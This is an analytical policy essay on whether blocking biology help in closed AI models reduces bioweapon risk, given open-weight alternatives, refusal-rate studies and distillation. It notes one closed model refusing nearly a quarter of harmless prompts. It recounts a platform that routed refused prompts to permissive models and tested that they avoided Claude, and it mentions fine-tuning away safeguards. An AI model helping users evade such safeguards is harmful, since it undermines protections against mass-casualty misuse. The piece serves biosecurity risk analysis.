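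The intermediate results are more consistent with help that comes in degrees. People with models got further through the laboratory tasks even when they didn't finish, and Hong and colleagues argue that someone who reaches the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. An attacker could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. But partial progress helps an attacker only if it leads to a finished product, and the trial ended too early to show how often it would.

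The two views conflict less than they seem to. A trained virologist might need help with one step and a beginner with twenty. Even if each person has a sharp threshold that a model must reach to be of real help, those thresholds differ, so each improvement in the models helps a few more people, and help rises gradually across the whole population of would-be attackers. The frontier's lead matters to the extent that people's thresholds lie between the capabilities of the best open-weight model and the best closed one.

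### Novices and trained biologists

Trained biologists probably benefit more from that lead than novices do. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included figures off by a factor of ten and quantities that turned out to be guesses.

A large uplift multiple can mean very little if the person started with almost no chance of success. Suppose one model's plan contains seven critical errors and a better model's plan contains four, which is close to the averages for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If a trained biologist has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the rest, the chance of catching them all is 21% with the weaker model and 41% with the better one. For a novice who has a 20% chance of catching each error, it rises from about 0.001% to 0.16%. The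 novice's chance grows more than a hundredfold but is still tiny, while the biologist's rises by 20 percentage points.

There are many more novices than biologists, which partly makes up for this. With the better model in the example, 1,000 novices would produce about as many sound plans as four biologists. But the novices would still have to carry out the plans, and they would be at a disadvantage in the laboratory too.

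There is some direct evidence that expertise increases the benefit. In 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work on planning tasks related to biological threats, with or without GPT-4. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The result is only suggestive, because neither gain was statistically significant and GPT-4 is far behind even today's open-weight models.

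All the trials with trained biologists stop at written answers or plans. A mid-2026 review found no laboratory trial measuring how much models help them, and none appears to have come out since. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in the laboratory whether the designs from its Mythos 5 tests would work. The strongest evidence, from a randomised trial of real laboratory work, is therefore about people without that training, for whom frontier models' lead over open-weight ones probably matters least.

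Trained biologists are also better at using a downloaded model, because they can catch its mistakes. Blocking their access to the restricted model takes away only what it offers beyond the downloaded one, but that extra help may be far more useful to them than to a novice.

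## Estimating who would switch to an open-weight model

Trained biologists could get more out of a downloaded model than novices could, but only if they switch to one after a company blocks them. Nobody has measured the switching share (w in the formula), the fraction of blocked people who switch effectively. To measure it, a researcher would have to follow people whom a company had turned away, and the ones who matter most would hide what they did next.

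Some blocked users, but not all, would almost certainly switch to an open-weight model. A strong one costs a few dollars to use through a website, and some of the scientists Anthropic blocked were using software that automatically sent their questions to another model. However, Anthropic also found a blocked researcher who spent weeks working with the company's weakest models.

### What a blocked person has to manage

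A blocked person has to know that an alternative exists, gain access to it, get useful answers from it and recognise which answers are good. If nine in ten of the people who reach each step get past it, only about two-thirds get past all four.

Learning about an alternative is probably the easiest step in switching. Kimi K3 got a lot of publicity when it came out in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Finding out which models answer biology questions takes a little more effort, but users can do it by trying a few.

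Access is cheap for anyone willing to use a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and charges for each request. Thunder Compute, which rents out computing hardware, lists the price of Kimi K3 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, both from Moonshot and from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At those prices, sending the model ten million tokens and getting back one million, or roughly 750,000 words, would cost $45.

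Running the model privately requires expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion are active at a time, but the whole file, about 1.56 terabytes, has to fit in memory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, so a buyer would need 20 of them, or $800,000 worth, just to load the model. According to Northflank (2026), Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2.6 million at the same price.

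Smaller models need much less hardware. Thunder Compute says the older Kimi K2.6 runs on a single server and advertises suitable hardware from $1.09 an hour, although a full server probably costs several times that. Someone who doesn't mind a host seeing their questions can use the strongest open-weight model for the price of a meal, but someone who wants secrecy has to pay a great deal, accept a weaker model, or rent hardware from a company that knows who its customers are.

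Recognising good answers is the hardest step for a beginner. In the Active Site laboratory trial, people who used models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly. In the formula, someone who downloads a model and follows its mistakes is closer to someone who never switched. But that person would also have wasted much of the frontier model's help, so poor judgement lowers both qF and w.

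### How often models refuse

Getting a useful answer depends partly on whether the model answers at all. To measure this, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a study from SecureBio, had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 prompts by hand. They divided the prompts into three sets:

- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous knowledge, which the researchers think models should refuse to give to general users, including ordinary verified scientists.
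- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the public but could answer them for verified scientists, so this set is close to what a trusted-access tier unlocks.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though some come near the line, and models should always answer them.

The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. If a developer's own filter had not blocked the request, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what was requested.

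On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate among them, at 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%.

Marshall and colleagues also studied "model shopping", where a person takes a refused question to one model after another. The least cautious model, an open-weight one, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts by itself. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone who has found one permissive model has little reason to keep shopping, at least if they will accept any answer.

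Some blocked people wouldn't need an open-weight model. When the team retested four leading closed models in July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate had dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% within weeks, which left it only slightly stricter than gpt-oss-120b. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, mostly because Google had begun blocking requests before they reached the model. Google could make that change for all its users at once, which a developer can't do after publishing a model's weights.

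Some newer open-weight models may be stricter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that average covers many kinds of harm and can't be compared with BioTIER's results for biology. People can also still use older, more permissive models after a stricter one is released. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that they can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further.

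### Do strict closed models offer "little practical security"?

In its article about the study, SecureBio concludes that even the most robust closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. In the paper itself, Marshall and colleagues write more cautiously that one model's refusal policy gives incomplete protection while many capable models are available.

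SecureBio's conclusion holds only if a single model is both capable and permissive. The model that answered 379 prompts is weak evidence of this because its developer has since replaced it with a better one. GLM-5.2 is stronger evidence because it had the best open-weight score on the text questions of the virology test and refused only a third of the dangerous prompts. Such a model therefore exists for much of the practical virology knowledge in that test, but probably not yet for the specialised written questions in World-Class Biology, where the best open-weight model scored 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

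BioTIER can't settle the matter because it counts answers without checking whether they are right. A model that answers 95% of the prompts and gets a third of those answers right gives fewer correct answers than one that answers 60% and gets two-thirds right. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the information a person could get, and SecureBio plans to score the quality of answers next.

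Another limitation of the test strengthens SecureBio's case. Each prompt was a single message in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt. A persistent user would probably get more help from the strict closed models than their refusal rates suggest, so those models may protect less than they appear to, even before anyone switches to an open-weight model.

The conclusion also assumes that blocked people will switch to an open-weight model. In the earlier worked example, a block at parity prevented nothing if everyone switched, but it still prevented about a third of successful attacks if half did. "Little practical security" is about right for a person who knows the open-weight models well and needs only knowledge that they contain, but it is too strong as a description of everyone a company blocks.

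### What suspicious users did after Claude blocked them

The best evidence of how blocked people behave is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five biology cases. Only two involve people whom the biology classifier had blocked, and their responses differed.

One case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have given a virus more dangerous properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers knew that the blocks frustrated their customers, so they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

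Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and they wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Because the developers had made this change for everyone on the platform, a scientist using it didn't need to know that other models existed, choose one or open an account.

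The case shows that switching happens and that software can make it effortless, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the replacement models were open-weight. The platform also kept using Claude. Its developers had Claude write much of the code that routed prompts to other models, and Claude continued to edit the scientists' research papers.

In the other case, a researcher outside the United States was planning experiments on a different virus, one with pandemic potential. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, but the researcher stayed with Claude and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Marshall and colleagues found that these two models refuse 28.1% and 41.1% of dangerous prompts, respectively, while most of Anthropic's stronger models refuse more than 90%. Anthropic judged that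 the help was mostly clerical and much less than a better model would have given.

By then, anyone could use Kimi K2.6, which had scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The researcher may have used it too, as Anthropic can't see what its users do elsewhere. But a credible scientist with weeks to spend still did much of the work on a small Claude model, which suggests that habit and convenience affect which model people use.

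In the remaining three cases, Claude mostly helped. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two projects involved toxins that the classifier was not designed to cover. These users had no reason to look for another model, so their cases are evidence about g, the share of attempts that a block stops, but not about w.

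These cases can't show what share of people would switch, because they leave out anyone who switched completely. A person who left after one refusal would appear in Anthropic's records as a single blocked request, and a person who started with an open-weight model would not appear at all. The cases also involve working scientists, who Anthropic does not claim meant any harm, and a terrorist might be quicker than they were to leave a service that keeps records.

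Even so, some worrying users still choose closed services over free alternatives. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that state-linked actors "routinely evade our access controls". These actors probably wouldn't bother if they thought a model they could download served them equally well, though they may value Claude for its coding or writing more than for its biology.

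### What a company loses when a user leaves

A company that runs a closed service can see what its users ask and act on it. A single blocked request from a scientist led Anthropic to a whole platform, and Anthropic shared what it found with other AI companies and government authorities. If the scientist had typed the same request into a model on a private computer, no one else would have known.

Anthropic also learned things the users had not meant to reveal. In one of the toxin cases, a researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. An outsider reading the finished reports would have seen only the vague descriptions.

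Bans are less effective once users can switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic's report describes a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work, but the finished system kept running because it used language models on the agency's own premises. A ban would also fail to stop a biology project that had moved to a downloaded model.

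A hosted open-weight model falls in between, because the host can keep records and close accounts. But several companies may host the same weights, so if one bans a customer, the customer can go to another. Closed services have gaps too. The platform in the first case reached Claude partly through a service that stored no data, which hid the content of those requests.

The formula leaves out monitoring, which can change the answer. Suppose again that a would-be attacker has a 4% chance of success with the frontier model and a 3% chance with an open-weight one. If the company would catch a quarter of such people before they succeeded, their chance of success on an unrestricted but monitored service would also be 3%. Blocking people who would then switch to an unmonitored model would not reduce the risk. If the company would catch more than a quarter, blocking them would raise their chance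 of success.

No company publishes a catch rate, and it would be reckless to lift a block on the assumption that the rate is high, because help cannot be taken back once given. A fallback like Fable's avoids part of the dilemma, because a blocked user may stay with the weaker model, where Anthropic can keep monitoring them. A flat refusal gives people more reason to leave. Anthropic found the second virus researcher on a weaker model of this kind.

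### Impulsive, organised and expert attackers

Different attackers will switch at different rates. Zhang's taxonomy offers a way to distinguish them by rating each attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels with observable criteria. For AI skill, the lowest level is using existing chatbots, the second is running a model oneself, and the fourth is altering a model's weights.

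Zhang does not estimate switching but collects figures that help. Among 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Almost any such group could afford a hosted model, but almost none could buy the hardware to run Kimi K3. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about 5% took less than a day to plan and roughly a quarter took 20 days or less. Most plotters would therefore have had plenty of time to find another model. Most of these plots were not biological, and biological plots would usually take longer.

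The switching shares in the table are guesses based on these figures and on Anthropic's cases. The other two columns are invented to show how the groups combine.

| Attacker | Plausible switching share | Blocked attempts | Successes if they had the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 10–30% | 400 | 0.4 |
| Patient beginner | 30–60% | 400 | 4 |
| Organised group | 85–95% | 100 | 10 |
| Lone expert | 60–90% | 100 | 10 |

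Zhang defines impulsive attackers as people who go from idea to action in less than 24 hours. If a service blocked them, many would give up or accept whatever it offered instead. But nobody can make a biological weapon in a day, so deterring them prevents hardly any attacks unless their impulse would have grown into a longer project.

Patient beginners have months and can pay for hosting, so they should be able to use an open-weight model, but they would struggle to judge its answers. Many security specialists worry about this group. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states as AI's main threat.

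An organised group needs only one member who can set up a model for the rest. If each member independently has a 20% chance of being able to do this, a group of eight has an 83% chance of including someone who can. Recruiting for the skill would raise that chance. A group can also buy the service, as the scientists on the reseller platform did.

One of Zhang's example profiles, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, fits the lone expert well. This person has access to a university laboratory, several months, less than $1,000 and little experience of AI beyond ordinary chatbots. They could easily afford $45 for a hosted model and would catch many of the model's errors. The estimate for lone experts is lower than for an organised group because they may be set in their habits, like the researcher who stayed with Haiku, or may prefer to evade the controls on a better model.

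Using the middle of each range, we estimate that about 43% of the attempts in the table would switch. The share rises to about 75% when each group is weighted by how many successes it would have had with the frontier model. This is because the people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to find a substitute. A survey that only counted how many blocked users switched would therefore overstate how much a block protects. For organised groups and experts, most of that protection depends on the frontier model being better than the one they switch to, which lasts only until an open-weight model catches up.

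## Forecasting how long the gap will last

Against the attackers most likely to succeed, a block protects mainly to the extent that the frontier model is more capable than the best open-weight model. Closed models can keep that lead even as open-weight models eventually match each of their current abilities. An open-weight model might match Fable 5 next spring and still be well behind the newest closed model. Anyone could then download the ability that Anthropic restricts today, even though the lag between closed and open-weight models hadn't changed.

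### Why a fixed level of ability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained this pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of training a model to any given level falls. More developers can then afford to reach that level, and each developer gets a better model for the money it already spends. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget can therefore stay ahead for years, even as many others reach each level it has passed.

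Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* puts the scaling efficiency of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 2.5 times that of the company's previous generation, so the same ability should need roughly 40% of the computation. If a model with some level of biology skill costs $500 million to train, and each generation of methods brings the same improvement, the cost falls to $200 million, then $80 million, then $32 million. After one generation, a company that keeps spending $500 million gets a model that would have cost $1.25 billion with the old methods. The efficiency figure is one developer's figure for its own model, and the industry as a whole may be improving faster or slower.

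Models also get cheaper to run. In August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Kimi K3 needs at least $800,000 worth of chips, so an attacker who wants secrecy may have to wait for a smaller model to match it. The wait could be longer in biology if small models retain less of the rare knowledge.

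In the formula, each new closed model raises qF and reopens the gap, but nothing lowers qO. The people who switch to open models therefore become more dangerous every year, even if the lag stays at four months.

### What keeps open-weight models behind

The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and American export controls bar those companies from the most advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply scale up its computing and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. The controls have probably lengthened the lag, but they also encourage developers to find cheaper training methods, which lower everyone else's costs when published. Enforcement may also have gaps. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, alleges that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

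Data probably matters less for language models than for biological design models, because most written biology is public and any developer can train on it. Closed developers may still have private data, such as problems and reference answers that they paid specialists to write. That data, or the larger size of closed models, could explain why open-weight models trailed in the tests by about three months on routine laboratory methods and by more than six on specialised questions.

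Theft of a frontier model's weights could remove the lag overnight, but the public might not get access to them, since a state that stole them would have good reasons to keep them to itself. A leak is worse in this respect because it can make the weights available to anyone. In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and copies were circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week. The companies' biology tiers prevent approved users from leaking the weights because those users never receive them.

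The remaining cause is developers' choice of whether and when to publish their weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. If it had sold access for six months first, the measured lag could have been almost six months longer, even with no change in what Moonshot could build. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) attributes Chinese developers' willingness to publish weights to a commercial strategy of giving them away and selling services around them. That strategy would end if it stopped being profitable or if the Chinese government stopped approving of it.

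### Whether refusals slow distillation

Rivals that distil a closed model train on its answers, so if it refuses hazardous biology questions, they have no answers to those questions to copy. A public restriction may therefore slow open-weight models in the field it covers. The formula leaves out this effect.

The most suggestive evidence comes from cybersecurity. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. K3 came close to the leading closed models on many general benchmarks, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it performed significantly worse than the newest ones on cyber tasks. The Decoder regards these uneven results as support for the accusation. A model trained on a closed model's outputs would learn the skills available to the public but not those the developer withholds.

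The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may simply have put little effort into K3's security skills. Any delay also seems to have been short. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and about three months later an unrestricted version of its successor solved 90.5%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and gets rewarded for success. If K3 was weak because Fable had withheld answers, practice seems to have made up for them quickly.

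It is harder for a model to practice biology than hacking. A computer can check almost at once whether an attack on a program works, so a model can try thousands of times. Checking an answer about a failed experiment usually takes an expert, and sometimes another experiment. Good answers copied from a better model are therefore more useful in biology, and withholding them should delay weaker models for longer. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how much biology skill passes between models through distillation. Anthropic's reports of thousands of fake accounts show that others want its models' outputs, but they don't show how much biology those users obtained.

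A distiller can also get around one company's refusals in several ways. Fable's fallback, Opus 5, did nearly as well on the virology test, and a distiller can collect whatever answers its safeguards allow. The distiller can also turn to a competitor with looser safeguards. Once an open-weight model has a skill, other developers can copy it without fake accounts. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its new model, Inkling.

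Refusals therefore probably lengthen the lag somewhat for specialised biology questions that only one or two closed models can answer well. They probably have a negligible effect on the lag for questions that half a dozen models can already answer.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag themselves. In October 2026, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before publishing the weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

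Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each model had three attempts at each task. The released model, trained without the security data, solved 81%, and the other version solved 90.5%. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points that Moonshot had gained since K3.

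The filtering may have had only a modest effect because it started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added, so the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data before Moonshot began filtering.

Other developers did not have to follow Moonshot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's restraint would have done very little to hinder an attacker who could choose either model.

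The principle is also weaker than it sounds. Moonshot justifies K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Such a rule keeps the lag above zero, but it allows open-weight models to become more dangerous every time a closed developer releases something better. The closed models also come with filters and monitoring, so an open-weight model that stays three months behind them still gives people help that those filters were blocking.

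There is no sign that Moonshot removed biology data as it did cyber data. Maier, Constantin and *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* all describe the cyber removal, but none mentions a similar step for pathogens or toxins. Extending the rule to biology would have made sense, because K3 scored highest among open-weight models on two of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

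The best evidence that filtering can work in an open-weight language model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after automatically removing text that could teach a model about biological threats. They then trained the finished models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models that were protected only after they had been trained. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from the filtering.

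The usual alternative to data filtering is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to forget something. Unlearning mostly hides the knowledge, and researchers have recovered it with very little effort. Tse and colleagues rank data filtering among the most durable defences now available for open weights because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned.

Filtering has a serious weakness, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt or found through search. Similarly, OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data, but after the company retrained the model and gave it a web browser, the model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. So filtering should hinder a beginner, who doesn't know which papers to look for, more than a trained biologist, who may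 already have them.

Scale is another uncertainty, because Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may piece together more from the harmless text that remains. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability.

A filtered open-weight model is also worse at some legitimate scientific work, and no trusted-access tier restores the missing abilities. Some researchers have recently tried to solve this by confining selected abilities to separate modules during training. A developer could then publish the rest of the model and, in principle, offer the withheld modules to vetted laboratories. So far, researchers have demonstrated this separation only in small models.

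### Export controls

Governments can act quickly on a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam concludes that controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. To affect the lag in biology, governments would have to act before a model is published, through controls on chips or on the decision to release.

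In July, American officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged distillation, which prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A trade restriction would do little to prevent biology misuse. It might keep American companies from building on Kimi, but it would hardly stop someone from downloading a copy from a foreign website. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models do little to prevent misuse at home.

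China has more direct power over the developers that matter most here. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that Beijing appeared to be considering export restrictions that would include open weights. The draft that followed on 16 October is much milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

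Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But the restriction excludes models that are already open, and future open releases can get automatic licences. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that approval would in practice follow as soon as a company filed (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Selling foreigners access to a model through an API would not count as exporting the technology.

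As drafted, the rules would hardly delay the next Kimi. Five of the other items are in biomedicine, and they include technology related to pathogenic microorganisms, according to Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). However, the ministry's explanation of the AI items names hacking as the danger and does not mention AI help with biology. The draft could matter more later, because once developers have to file before they publish, the government can lengthen the lag by no longer approving some filings automatically.

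### A lower danger threshold for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, goes further, at least in writing. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. Their central proposal is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They argue that an open-weight developer cannot reduce the risk by monitoring or banning users, and that its model is available to every kind of attacker at once.

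Tse and colleagues would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Depending on the result, the developer would publish the weights (green zone), limit access or release the model in stages (yellow zone), or suspend the release (red zone).

Z.ai has already tried the middle course. In August 2026, it cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This delayed the release of the weights but did not prevent it. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

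The framework doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be. It takes its red lines for biology from an earlier document that covers AI models generally, and developers can ignore it. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That is reasonable if the frontier is safe, but in biology closed developers already consider their best models dangerous enough to restrict, so a model some way behind them could also be too dangerous. A developer who applied the lower threshold strictly would catch such a model, but one in a hurry could cite the recommendation for lighter checks instead.

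Even so, Z.ai's involvement matters because it helped write the framework and its earlier model, GLM-5.2, is capable in virology and permissive. If Z.ai applied a strict biology threshold to its next model, the company would hold back one of the strongest alternatives to a blocked closed model.

### What would close the biology gap or widen it

A leak of a frontier model would close the gap immediately, whatever everyone else had done. A plateau in closed models would close it more slowly, perhaps within a release or two, and GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed biology results may be an early sign of one. If biology answers could be checked cheaply and automatically, that would also help open-weight developers catch up, because their models could then practise on biology problems as K3.1 Pro did on software.

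The gap would widen if progress came to depend on things those developers can't copy or afford, such as private laboratory data or much larger training runs. Tighter chip controls would help for a while. In an article on technological competition with China, Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time but doubts that they can succeed once innovation has spread around the world.

Restraint by open-weight developers would also widen the gap if nearly all of them took part. Suppose two developers can each build an open-weight model with some hazardous biology skill, and each has an 80% chance of filtering the skill out or withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 64%. With five developers it is 33%, and with ten it is 11%. As training costs fall, more developers can build such models, so an agreement among the few companies near the frontier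 would be easier to reach now than in two years.

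## Valuing a delay of months

Some open-weight developer will probably publish any given biology skill sooner or later, so restricting public access to a closed model can only delay its spread. A delay of a few months is still worth something, even if the danger returns afterwards, because people are safer in the meantime. It is worth much more if somebody uses the time to build defences. Critics of tiers often discount this benefit, arguing that a company gains nothing by turning scientists away if everyone will be able to download the same help a few months later.

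### Toner's case for using the time

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner made the best-known argument for treating the lag as time to prepare. She starts from the fact that any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach, and so spreads. She observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can track who leads in AI by watching the few largest clusters, because the leader will need one. But to stop novices from getting help with a known pathogen, it has to deny them a fixed level of ability, which more developers can reach every year.

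Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon steadily falling. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective with every advance. Toner expects the same of any attempt to permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading.

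The lag is still useful on this view. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Biosecurity defenders could use it to improve the screening of DNA orders, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner offers this list as a sketch and claims no expertise in biosecurity.

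There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers and governments can delay a capability from becoming widely available, and Toner favours limited, targeted efforts to do so. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, for example by running uplift trials, so that defensive work starts sooner. Toner judged in 2025 that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer for that capability had therefore begun.

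Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or the defences might be too hard to build in time. Someone might also find a technique that makes already published models much more capable, which would end a buffer without warning.

### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Toner was replying partly to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that governments should keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists for as long as possible. The paper proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards on the models that people use.

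Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is strongest in biology, where defence is slow. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a cure for an engineered pathogen takes much longer, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. They point out that many viruses still have no cure. If no realistic programme could protect people within the buffer, people would be about as exposed at its end as at its beginning.

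Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on keeping weights from terrorists, because they think that keeping them from a superpower's spies would cripple an AI company. They think open publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, and they propose an international red line against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and argue that countries share an interest in keeping terrorists away from self-replicating weapons that are very hard to control. Their plan includes a trusted-access tier, which would give legitimate virologists access to closed models after identity checks.

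Judged by test scores, developers have already crossed that line, because anyone can download a model that outscores expert virologists. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that these scores overstate how much a model helps, so governments could still set the line higher. But they would have to agree on where to set it, and the cost of reaching any such line would keep falling while they negotiated.

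Sayash Kapoor, who led the earlier work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into defence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A cheaper way of training models could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if no other defences were ready. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill wherever the advice comes from. Screening DNA orders therefore helps against someone using a closed model, a downloaded model or a textbook, and will still help when new models come out.

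Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about the powers a government would need. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license models and restrict open weights, and it would probably demand more as models improved. A company's own tier raises less concern because it gives the state no new powers, though it is still precautionary and burdens innocent scientists. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that more time could give defenders the advantage.

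The weak point of their position is that it depends on somebody building the defences. They admit that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, areas where the US federal government has a poor record. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much easier to arrange.

The three positions overlap a good deal. Toner would accept some restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan would accept some delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues want DNA companies to screen orders as well. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to build an adequate defence. A delay of a few months is useful if the defence takes two years, but leaves nearly all the danger in place if it takes twenty. A twenty-year wait would be a good reason to want lasting controls, but it wouldn't make them easier to enforce.

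### What four months might be worth

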